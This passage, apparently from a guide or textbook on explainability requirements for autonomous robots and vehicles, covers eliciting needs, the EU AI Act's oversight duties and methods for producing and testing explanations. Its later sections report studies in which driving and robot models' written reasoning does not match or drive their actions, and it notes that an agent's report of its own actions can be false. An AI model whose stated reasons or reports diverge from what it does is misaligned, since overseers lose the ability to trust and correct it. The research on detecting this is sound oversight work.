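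Open questions, such as "What would you like the robot to explain?", avoid suggesting answers. But they introduce hypothetical bias, because people have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted. A supervisor in a meeting room may well think of a dramatic collision and forget the puzzling pauses that happen several times a day.

It helps to ask users about times they actually needed an explanation. Droste and colleagues did this with open survey questions in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024). Deters and colleagues asked 66 people to name the three software systems they had used most recently, recall what they had needed explained, and describe what they did then. From the answers they compiled 17 kinds of user behaviour and eight kinds of system event that might signal a need for explanation, along with 14 emotions and physical reactions. Some of these suggest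 when to offer an explanation. A person who mistypes a password once probably needs none, but one who mistypes it several times does. For the robot, the equivalent might be a supervisor who opens the same camera view three times in a minute. These signals come from people's memories of their own behaviour, so a team should treat them as candidates to test.

Another option is to observe which explanations people request. In an earlier study, Deters and colleagues gave participants an explainer available at every point in a system and recorded which explanations they opened. Each one took time and attention, so participants' choices took that effort into account. The researchers consider this method impractical for real products because someone has to write every explanation in advance. That is a serious obstacle for a large software package but less of one for a robot that chooses among three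 actions. The robot's team could put a "why?" button in a mock control room, play recorded deliveries and log which decisions make supervisors press it.

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared three ways of asking. The setting was a German IT consulting company, and the questions were all about the same web-based personnel software. The study used 18 interviews, two focus groups of six people and an online survey, which 895 people started and 277 finished, leaving 188 usable responses. Nine interviewees and one focus group worked from the start with a checklist of kinds of explanation need, such as system behaviour or privacy. Everyone else answered freely first and saw the checklist afterwards. With the late checklist, the results were as follows:

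| Method | People | Distinct needs | Needs per person | Needs per hour of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

The interviews and the survey turned up mostly different needs, with only 25 appearing in both. More than a fifth of the survey answers repeated a need someone else had already given. Interviewees who saw the checklist late produced more needs on average than those who had it from the start (14.8 each against 11.7). The researchers therefore recommend combining interviews with surveys and asking open questions before introducing the checklist.

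The differences are between very small groups at one company, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The focus groups also met in person, while everything else took place online. Counting needs is a bigger worry if the aim is a short list of requirements, because people who say yes to everything produce a high count. People may have forgotten the needs that appeared only after the checklist, or they may have agreed to them because somebody suggested them.

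The advice still suits a hospital quite well. The team can interview every supervisor because there are few of them, but needs a survey to reach the hundreds of ward staff. Either way, the answers are candidates to test with a prototype.

### A trial at Daimler Truck

After engineers collect needs, they have to write them down and check them. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, followed eight practitioners at Daimler Truck through the whole process. RE stands for requirements engineering, the work of finding, writing and checking requirements. The practitioners worked on a real product, Active Side Guard Assist, which watches the side of a truck for cyclists and pedestrians. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded and analysed what they said.

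There were three steps: elicitation, meaning finding out what is needed, then specification and validation. At each step the participants split into three groups, and each group tried a different established technique. Between elicitation and specification, researchers and participants merged the results into one document and the groups changed members. Every technique ran into trouble:

| Step | Technique | Main difficulties |
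|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Interviews | People understood "explanation" differently and had no shared vocabulary. |
| Elicitation | Brainstorming | Discussion drifted to familiar properties, and a few people dominated. |
| Elicitation | Task analysis | Participants struggled to say where in the workflow an explanation belonged. |
| Specification | Structured natural language | Requirements overlapped, mixed levels of abstraction and were hard to test. |
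| Specification | Use case diagrams | The diagrams had no good place for a concern that affects many functions, and acceptance criteria were missing. |
| Specification | Softgoal graphs, which map how goals help or hinder each other | The graphs were complex and demanded an early understanding of the whole system. |
| Validation | Structured user feedback | Requirements were too vague to measure, and judgements depended on context. |
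| Validation | Walkthroughs | Requirements lacked detail, were hard to trace and did not cover all stakeholders. |
| Validation | Compliance checking | Legal terms were ambiguous, and transparency conflicted with confidentiality. |

Habiba and colleagues argue that the participants wrote vague requirements because they never agreed on what an explanation was. As a result, by the validation step they often discussed whether the sentences were clear instead of whether the explanations would help anyone understand or decide. This account is plausible, and it is a good reason to settle who an explanation is for and which of that person's questions it should answer before choosing a notation.

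The results are preliminary, from the first of three planned phases, and the difficulties may have other causes. All eight participants were engineers or researchers, and only one had advanced experience with requirements. No truck driver took part, so the participants had to guess what a driver would want to know. Two people did the compliance check, and neither was a lawyer. The study also had no comparison task, so the difficulties may not be specific to explanations. The participants might have struggled just as much to write requirements for ease of use, for example.

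### Ten properties of a well-worded requirement

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi and colleagues worked on a narrower problem, how to word the requirement once a team knows what people need. They collected desirable properties from eight core sources, interviewed three developers and had 20 practitioners rate the usefulness of 21 properties. They ended up with ten, each with an instruction for the writer:

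| Property | Instruction, in brief |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise, measurable terms. Avoid "fast" or "intuitive". |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences. |
| Understandability | Use plain language and consistent terms. |
| Verifiability | Give measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages. |
| Readability | Keep the wording simple. |
| Structuredness | Follow a template. |
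| Singularity | Put one aspect in each requirement and split the rest. |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements such as "good" or "attractive". |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and expand abbreviations. |
| Completeness | State the actor, trigger, system behaviour and expected outcome. |

Several of these overlap, and clarity, understandability and readability lead to much the same advice. Singularity would mean splitting the delivery robot's requirement into four, because it covers content, form, timing and supervisors' decisions at once. A tester could then report that the message was right but arrived late.

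Two omissions matter more than the overlaps. Obaidi and colleagues left out correctness, which the practitioners ranked among the most important properties, because nobody can judge it from the text alone. They left out suitability for the audience for a similar reason. A requirement can therefore have all ten properties and still specify an explanation that no supervisor needs.

Obaidi and colleagues also built the ten properties into a writing tool based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. The tool drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests fixes. Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, a reduction of 23.5%. Eighteen software developers then rated both sets, and their ratings showed no significant difference in how well written the requirements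 were or how much they would help with implementation.

The time saving is uncertain. Everyone wrote by hand first, so some of the gain may come from practice, and the statistical model's estimate of the effect ranged from a reduction of more than half to none. The quality result is also weak, because a study with 18 raters could easily miss a real difference. The raters judged wording, and nobody built the explanations or tried them on users. Even if the saving is real, 26 seconds per requirement is very little compared with the hours it takes to find out what people need.

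One of the tool's two lowest-rated requirements was for explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand", with tooltips and clear error messages as suggestions. It didn't specify which parts of the app were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check them. A stronger language model would probably write a better sentence, but someone would still have to specify which screen had confused the user.

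### Changing the system so that nobody has to ask

The other low-rated requirement was for error-free juice quantities in a shopping list. The user behind it wanted the quantities corrected rather than explained. Obaidi and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing three responses to an explanation need: replying to the user directly, putting an explanation in the product, or adapting the system so that the need shrinks or disappears.

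Such cases seem to be common. In the comparison of interviews, focus groups and surveys, 12% to 22% of the needs that people reported with the late checklist, depending on the method, were categorized as "feature missing". When asked what they needed explained, these people named something the software could not do.

Suppose the log from the mock control room shows that supervisors press "why?" most often when the robot stops for reflections on a polished floor. The team could require a message such as "Stopped: possible reflection", but it could also improve the sensor or have the robot check with a second sensor before it stops. Similarly, if supervisors keep asking why the robot has halted outside the lift, requiring it to wait three metres from the doors may help more than any explanation. Requirements for the robot's behaviour are often easier to test than requirements for its explanations,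 because a tester can measure a distance of three metres without recruiting participants.

An adaptation rarely removes the need for an explanation entirely. A better sensor will still make mistakes, and because they are rarer, the supervisor will be less prepared for them, the problem Bainbridge described. The investigator will still want the log to give the reason for each stop. But it is worth asking, for each explanation on the list, whether the behaviour it would explain should exist.

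### What the EU AI Act requires

Some explanation requirements come from the law. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, and two of its articles are directly relevant to explanations.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy, the arrangements for human oversight and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

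Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system safely

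These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, largely because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

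Most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft, because their safety laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Daimler Truck's side-guard function falls under one of the vehicle laws, so any such duty on its engineers would come from vehicle regulations rather than the AI Act.

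The delivery robot has probably just moved to the same regulatory route. The 2026 regulation transferred machinery to Section B and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether those requirements will cover this robot depends partly on whether its AI is a safety component. Software that keeps the robot from hitting a patient seems to be one, but software that only picks the quicker corridor probably isn't, because the regulation's preamble excludes functions that solely improve performance or convenience.

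These requirements don't give testers a pass criterion, because "sufficiently", "appropriately" and "correctly" leave open how well a person must do, at what task and how quickly. The vagueness is justified because the Act covers both software that ranks job applicants and software that controls machines. A ten-second limit that suits a machine in a hospital corridor would make no sense for a recruiter.

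The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, and a system that conforms to them counts as meeting the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Even a finished standard might check only that a function exists, as the IEEE draft does.

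For now, a team has to write its own criterion and record which legal duty it serves. The delivery robot's team could cite the test in which twelve supervisors judge 20 waits each next to "interpret its output correctly" in the robot's file. A lawyer may still object that overriding 90% of the mistaken waits is not enough, but the team can respond by improving the message and running the test again.

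## How a system produces explanations and whether they are true

The robot can meet a requirement to show the expected wait and the cost of the best detour only if its software calculates those values. A route planner that compares costs can pass its numbers to the display, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into wheel speeds has no list of reasons to show. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models that are interpretable by design from methods that explain a finished model. Such methods add a second calculation, which may not match the one that produced the behaviour.

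### Reading the reason from a decision trace

Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a set of conditions and actions that the software checks in a fixed order, several times a second. A simple one for the delivery robot might look like this:

1. If the battery is below 15%, return to the charger.
2. If the way ahead is clear, drive on.
3. If the obstacle is on wheels and waiting costs less than the best detour, wait.
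4. If there is a detour, take it.
5. Otherwise, stop and call the supervisor.

To explain a decision, the software looks up which conditions held, finds the rule that produced the action and puts the logged values into a prepared sentence, such as "Returning to charger: battery at 12%". This is fast, and the sentence gives the actual cause as long as engineers have attached it to the right rule. These explanations usually go wrong when a sentence is attached to the wrong rule, for example because a programmer split one rule into two and left the old sentence on both.

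A trace also repeats the camera software's mistakes, such as mistaking a reflection for an obstacle. If a neural network decides whether the obstacle is on wheels, the trace contains the network's answer but no reason for it.

A language model can write the tree itself. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action for Policy Reasoning in Multi-Arm Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a system in which every step in the tree has a written rationale and a sensor check, such as whether the gripper has closed. The check can catch a failed grasp, but it doesn't show that the rationale is the real reason for the step.

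### Forcing the alternative and comparing costs

A planner can answer a contrastive question by working out the plan it rejected. Suppose the robot is waiting behind a trolley in corridor A, and the supervisor asks, "Why did you not take corridor B?" The inputs are the question, the map, the robot's position and the planner's cost rules, all as they stood when the robot made its decision. The software then takes four steps:

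1. Turn the question into a constraint: the route must go through corridor B.
2. Run the planner again with that constraint and everything else unchanged.
3. Compare the two plans item by item.
4. Report the differences that decided the matter.

In this invented example, the planner counts one point per second and adds penalties for busy areas and for doors that staff have to open:

| Cost item | Chosen plan: corridor A | Forced plan: corridor B |
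|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 90 | 150 |
| Expected wait for the trolley | 40 | 0 |
| Door that staff must open | 0 | 60 |
| Busy areas | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 230 |

The robot can answer, "Corridor B would take 20 seconds longer, and someone would have to open a door." The planner can also calculate when its choice would change. Corridor A's penalty is 100 points plus the wait, so corridor B has the lower penalty once the expected wait exceeds 130 seconds.

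Reporting the 90-point difference as 90 seconds would be an easy mistake. Only 20 of those points are time, and the rest are penalties that a developer chose in order to spare staff and avoid crowds. A supervisor who can see a porter already holding the door open has a good reason to override the robot, but will only know this if the message mentions the door.

If the software replans from the present situation, after the trolley has moved, it will explain a decision that the robot never faced. A planner that stops searching after a fixed time may find that the forced plan scores better than the one it chose. The planner then simply missed corridor B, and a template that always reads "B would be worse" will be false. The comparison also depends on the planner's map, so it can't show that somebody removed the door last month.

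### Splitting a learned controller's expected reward

Some controllers learn by trial and error instead of planning with fixed costs. In reinforcement learning, the controller receives a score, called a reward, for what happens after each action. It learns to estimate the total future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. That single number explains nothing, but engineers can train the controller to estimate named parts of it separately:

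Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_contact(s, a) + Q_blocking(s, a)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action and each *Q* is an expected future reward. For the robot behind the trolley, the estimates might be:

| Part of the reward | Wait | Reroute | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | −6 | −9 | +3 |
| Contact with people | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Blocking the corridor | −5 | −1 | −4 |
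| Total | −12 | −14 | +2 |

The output is a sentence such as "Waiting is quicker and passes fewer people, although it blocks the corridor." A supervisor who knows that a surgical bed is on its way can see that the robot has probably underestimated how much blocking the corridor matters.

The team has to choose the parts before training. If it fits them to a finished controller, they may not add up to the number the controller used. Even when they do, each part is a learned prediction and may be badly wrong in an unusual situation. The table also doesn't show what in the camera image led the controller to predict likely contact with people.

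### Highlighting parts of an image

A saliency map colours an image to show which areas most influenced one of a network's outputs, such as the label "obstacle". The software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, or covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the network again to see how the output changes.

If a map highlights a shiny patch of floor, a maintenance engineer investigating an unexplained stop has a strong lead. The map is less useful to the supervisor, because it shows where the network detected something but not what the network identified it as, or why that led to a stop. People can easily fill in the missing explanation themselves. An engineer who sees the wheels of a bed highlighted may conclude that the network recognises beds by their wheels, when it was responding to the shadow underneath.

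Covering patches also creates images unlike any in the network's training data, so a large change in its output may only be a response to the grey square itself. A useful check is to scramble the network's learned values and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it was showing edges in the photograph and had little to do with what the network learned.

### Summarising a controller through selected situations

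All the methods so far explain one decision at a time. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the EU's aviation safety agency and the flight-software company Daedalean, distinguishes these from methods that explain a whole system. A new supervisor needs a whole-system explanation before the first shift, to learn what the robot generally does.

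One approach is to show a few well-chosen moments from a large set of recorded runs. Software scores each moment by how much the choice of action mattered, for instance by the gap between the controller's estimates for its best and worst actions. It then picks the highest-scoring moments, removes near-duplicates and plays the rest as short clips. A supervisor might watch ten clips from a thousand hours of deliveries, including one of the robot meeting a bed at the lift doors.

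The selection can mislead. Dramatic moments show little about the routine waits that fill most of a shift, and if all ten clips happen to end well, the supervisor may expect too much of the controller. More seriously, the controller's own estimates determine which moments count as important. If they wrongly rate stopping across the lift doors as almost harmless, those moments get a low score and the summary leaves them out.

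### Asking a language model for the reason

A language model can give a reason, in ordinary sentences, for almost any decision. In the simplest arrangement, it summarises the robot's log for the supervisor. The summary may include a plausible cause that isn't in the log, so the team should check every stated value against the log, as it would with a template.

A vision-language-action model produces both the explanation and the action. It takes camera images and an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then produces a movement, such as a path for a car or a motion for a robot arm. The reasoning cannot always affect the movement, although it looks like the cause because it comes first. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, note that the driving model OneVL calculates its actions from internal values generated before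 the text, so changing the text could not change the actions.

Software agents that write out their reasoning have the same problem. The text can omit what caused an action, and an agent's report of what it did can be false.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what caused the behaviour, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. "Stopped: brightness of floor region 14 above limit" may be exactly true and still make no sense to a supervisor. "Waiting for the trolley to move" sounds sensible even if the trolley had nothing to do with the wait.

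Reasoning can also improve a machine's performance without being faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning that improves performance "functional". They tested a driving model on 200 scenes before and after further training. The planned paths often improved even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that written reasoning helps a robot when it shapes what the model learns internally. Training a robot to write reasons may therefore make it work better, even if it doesn't act on the reasons it writes.

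### Changing the stated cause, then something else

Engineers can test faithfulness by changing the cause that the explanation gives and checking whether the behaviour changes. They then put it back and change something that the explanation left out. Take the robot that turned back with a low battery while its display read "corridor blocked". Under the behaviour tree above, replaying the decision in simulation would give these results:

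| | Battery at 12% | Battery at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley in the corridor | Turns back to charge | Waits |
| Corridor clear | Turns back to charge | Drives on |

With the battery at 12%, removing the trolley doesn't change what the robot does, so the displayed reason fails the test. Charging the battery does change what the robot does, although the battery did not appear in the message.

A failed test doesn't always show that an explanation is false. Suppose the robot's battery is low and builders have also closed the corridor. Either cause is enough to make the robot turn back, so it still turns back when testers change only one, and both causes look irrelevant. Testers have to change both together, or read the trace to see which rule applied.

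A pass shows that the behaviour depended on the stated cause in that situation, but not that this was the only cause or that the next explanation will be right in a different corridor. No team can vary everything that an explanation leaves out, so it makes sense to start with the factors most likely to matter, such as the battery, the robot's speed, the lighting and the age of the map.

When a model writes its reasons before acting, testers can also edit that text while leaving the camera images unchanged. If the model acts on its reasoning, changing "left" to "right" should move the planned path, while a paraphrase should have very little effect. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each real edit. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo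 and colleagues, 2026) feeds the model's own text back through the editing software to confirm that the software itself changes nothing.

Foutter and colleagues formalize this idea as a chain from the camera images to a scene description, a justification, a decision and finally a path. In a fully faithful model, the images affect the path only through this chain. If testers replace the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the images show. This standard is very strict. A car that ignored an inserted "turn right" because its cameras showed a wall would fail, even though turning would be dangerous.

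Because such tests are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues also define a weaker property, consistency. They check five pairs of steps, such as whether the justification supports the decision and whether the path carries it out. Each pair scores 1 if the two steps are consistent and 0 if not, and the overall score is the product:

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

One inconsistent pair brings the score to 0. A fully faithful model would always score 1, but so would a model that computed its path some other way and generated an explanation to match. A consistency test can therefore detect unfaithful explanations but can't confirm that an explanation is faithful.

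### How often driving models do what they write

Many current driving models fail even the weaker check. Wagner and colleagues tested ten models on rare situations, such as road closures, accidents and bad weather, from a new dataset of a thousand recorded scenarios. They used a small classifier to pick out the steering and acceleration actions in each model's text, then compared these with the model's planned path. The path matched all the stated actions in about 50% of scenarios for the most consistent model and 3% for the least consistent. This measure is demanding because one mismatch out of four actions counts as a failure. Between 50% and 77% of individual stated actions matched, depending on the model.

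When text and path disagreed, the text was usually better. Wagner and colleagues fed the stated actions into a simple model of how a car moves, and the resulting paths scored higher than the models' original paths for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, versions of Nvidia's driving model and the best planners in the test. Although the text from most of these models is decent advice on how to drive, it is a poor guide to what the car will do next, which is what a supervisor needs to know.

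Some of the disagreement may come from the classifier misreading the text, although it scored 0.95 out of 1 when the researchers tested it on reworded actions in three languages. They also scored the planned paths without simulating how other road users would react.

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check. When a model's text said the car would go left or right, they looked at which side of the car's initial heading the planned path ended on. A model called AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because its text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right will still end up on the right.

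### Agreement without dependence

AutoVLA looks like the more honest model until someone edits its text. Manalu and colleagues changed the text in several ways and measured how far the planned path moved on average, beyond the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. These are the results for the dataset on which they tested both models:

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
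|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 m | under 0.01 m |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 m | 0.10 m |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 m | 0.64 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.48 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 m | 0.60 m |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether there is any text than on what the text says. Alpamayo's path does depend on the content, but even the largest shift from changing the text is only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA's text matches its actions better than Alpamayo's, even though its path relies less on what the text means. This is likely because the camera images produce both the text and the path, so the two agree without either causing the other.

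Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, studied a driving model called ORION, whose text and actions agreed in at least 74% of cases in every type of scene, and usually much more often. They took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty simulated road. The planned distance fell at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. This effect did not seem to depend on the text's meaning, because shuffling the words into nonsense gave almost the same result (81.4% of steps and 0.43 metres). Repeating the single word "depicts" cut the distance by 0.85 metres.

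ORION would have passed a test of whether its reasoning affects its driving if only the original text had been inserted. The shuffled version showed that the effect did not depend on meaning, so any team that edits a model's text should include a nonsense version.

### Why the same model can pass one test and fail another

Alpamayo 1.5 did much better in the same study. On the empty road, Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead, and the vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. Text about speeding up slightly lengthened its planned path. The researchers treat these effects as upper limits because the model had learned from real camera footage, and the simulated images may have weakened its vision.

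Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text seems to affect its driving much less when there is a real obstacle ahead. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stopped car 8 metres ahead of the model in a simulator and turned the car from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to drive changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the car also changed the camera image, so the researchers treat this result only as supporting evidence. When they swapped the reasoning text between 120 real driving clips, the text had the smallest effect on forward motion of any input they tested.

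The car's own recent speed, which explanations of this kind rarely mention, had the largest effect. Removing the speed history shifted the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Changing this unstated cause revealed that the plan mostly continues the speed at which the car was already travelling, whereas a passenger who reads "slowing for the stopped vehicle" would reasonably assume that the stopped vehicle controls the braking. Relying on past speed can have serious consequences. In 13 of 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake for a vehicle that had stopped ahead, it slowed down but still hit the vehicle.

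These findings are consistent if text matters most when the other inputs don't settle the decision. On an empty road, for example, the car can either slow down or speed up, and the text can influence which it does. This would also explain why better reasoning can improve Alpamayo's driving. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a second model to steer Alpamayo's text towards correct statements, and the collision rate on 300 difficult simulated clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

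Experiments on robot arms show a similar pattern. Karnik and colleagues also studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning before each short burst of arm movement. When the text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved the right way in 9.0% of cases, the wrong way in 14.9%, and no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. The 9.0% probably understates how well text and movement agree, because a gripper that already holds an object does not need to close, and an arm may have to reach the object first. These reasons account less well for the cases in which the gripper moved the wrong way.

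They then replaced the reasoning text in 100 simulated tasks. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning, 91% with the intended actions reversed, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. There was no sign that the reasoning helped, but with only 100 tasks, the test could have missed a real difference of up to about ten percentage points.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a very different result from the same model. They used ten tasks set in one scene, so the camera image doesn't show which task the robot should do. When they swapped the names of objects in the reasoning, the success rate fell by 20.8 percentage points. When they gave the robot a wrong instruction but the correct reasoning, it regained 47.8 of the percentage points it had lost with the wrong instruction.

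The delivery robot's team should therefore test explanations in the situations where supervisors will rely on them. Even if the robot's text controls its movements in an empty corridor, it may not do so when the robot is in front of a bed, which is the situation a supervisor is likely to ask about.

### Making the action follow the stated reason

Engineers can also change the system so that its words and actions have to agree. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the robot writes a plan and generates several candidate movements. Software simulates the outcome of each, and a vision-language model picks the one that best matches the plan. The method beat earlier ones by up to 15% on tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways. It requires predicting outcomes before the robot moves, which is harder in a busy corridor than on a simulated table.

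Foutter and colleagues worked on training instead. They built a model that judges the five pairs of steps and used its judgments as a reward. The share of fully consistent explanations on German roads rose to 61.4%, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths, while path errors grew by about 4%. They also edited unexpected hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. Both their model and Alpamayo 1.5 failed in more than nine out of ten of these scenes. Their model gave an appropriate reason and a matching response in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, but this difference of about two scenes is too small to show a real improvement.

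Training can encourage agreement between a system's explanations and its actions but doesn't guarantee it. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guarantees mainly come from rule-based software outside the driving model. This approach is realistic for a robot with three actions. The team could let a language model choose "wait" and have ordinary code carry out exactly that choice, so that the action on the display always matches what the robot does. The displayed reason could still be wrong, because the model's choice might have depended on something missing from its explanation.

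### Recording internal states during tests

All these tests are easier when engineers can see what happened inside the system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a way to do this called cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build in tools that record the system's sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers then display these records and vary the conditions to see how the system responds. The guidebook covers military systems, but the method is not specific to them.

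The main benefit of the records is that they can help testers tell a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The maintenance engineer with eleven unexplained stops faces this problem. For every decision, the delivery robot could record the type of obstacle and how certain the software was, the estimated position and its uncertainty, the rule that applied, the costs of the rejected routes and the message on the supervisor's screen. If nine of the stops happened at the same spot, and each time the software was confident there was an obstacle but the camera picture was empty, the engineer should check the floor and the sensor. If the position became uncertain before each stop, the map is more likely to be the cause.

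The guidebook also recommends a test interface that lets testers adjust sensor readings and inject faults. The delivery robot's team would need one to run the trolley-and-battery test on the real robot instead of a simulated one.

The Department of Defense describes cognitive instrumentation as an emerging method with few resources to support it. It adds cost and complexity and can produce more data than testers can handle. According to the guidebook, the records still may not make some AI components understandable.

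In a study by Cercola and colleagues, for example, a simple decoder reading Alpamayo 1.5's internal visual data could tell scenes with an obstacle from empty ones almost perfectly. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model planned paths that ran into it. A tester who found the obstacle in the internal data might well conclude that the model had taken it into account. To check, the tester would have to remove the obstacle and see whether the path changed.

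## What to show, when to show it, and when explanation cannot help

A robot that faithfully records its reasons holds far more information than its supervisor can use, so the team has to choose a few log items to display and decide when each should appear. Teams usually start with situation awareness when choosing the items.

### Three levels of awareness and a display for each

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. The delivery robot's supervisor perceives that robot 4 has stopped in corridor A, understands that a trolley is blocking the robot and that the robot is carrying insulin to ward 6, and anticipates that a porter will move the trolley within a minute. A supervisor who gets the first two right can still make a bad decision by expecting the trolley to stay all afternoon.

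In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used these levels to work out what a machine should show the person supervising it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, summarise the levels of this agent-transparency model as the machine's purpose and intention, the rationale for its decision, and the outcome it projects. Designs based on the model often show the machine's uncertainty too. A version for the delivery robot might look like this:

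| Level | Information | Display element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goal and action | A map symbol labelled "Waiting", with the destination "Ward 6" |
| 2 | Reasoning | "Trolley ahead" and the cost of the detour, beside the live camera picture |
| 3 | Predicted outcome | A bar that counts down the expected wait, and the new arrival time |
| 3 | Uncertainty | A range for the wait, such as "1 to 6 min", and a dashed outline around an obstacle that the software cannot identify confidently |

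The prediction and its uncertainty matter most when the supervisor is deciding whether to override the software. If the software mistakes a parked bed for a trolley, the action and the reasoning look the same as they would for a real trolley. Only the dashed outline or the camera picture would give the supervisor a reason to doubt the identification.

The model does not precisely define which facts belong at which level. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) cite an earlier review that found researchers had interpreted the levels differently, which may partly explain their conflicting results. A requirement should therefore list the items the screen must show, since "level 2 transparency" could mean several different displays.

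Users may not always need every level. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) proposes that people doing a familiar task can often infer a machine's intent from its visible actions, while those doing an unfamiliar task need to be told its reasoning or predictions. This suits a supervisor in their first week but is riskier for an experienced one, who may recognise an ordinary wait so quickly that they overlook an unusual one.

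### A time budget for one intervention

The requirement written earlier gave the robot one second to display its message and the supervisor ten seconds to accept or override the wait. If the ten seconds start when the robot makes its decision, the budget might be:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The message appears | 1 s |
| The supervisor, who is watching another robot, notices it | 2.5 s |
| The supervisor reads it | 2 s |
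| The supervisor checks the camera picture and decides | 3 s |
| The supervisor clicks "accept" or "override" | 1.5 s |
| Total | 10 s |

These times are invented, and the team should replace them with measurements from its mock control room. Adults read ordinary English at roughly four words a second, so they can read about eight words in two seconds. This 28-word message takes about seven seconds to read, so the supervisor would respond about five seconds late: "The robot is waiting because a trolley is blocking the corridor. The trolley will probably move within a minute, and a detour would take about four minutes longer."

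"Trolley. Wait 1 min. Detour +4 min." is seven words long and fits. But abbreviations can waste more time than they save if the supervisor has to work out whether the four minutes include the wait. Training can clear up this ambiguity for supervisors, but probably not for a nurse who sees the message once a month.

The budget also assumes that only one robot needs attention at a time. If two send messages at the same moment, the supervisor reaches the second message after ten seconds and still needs 6.5 seconds to read, decide and click, which is too slow even with the short message.

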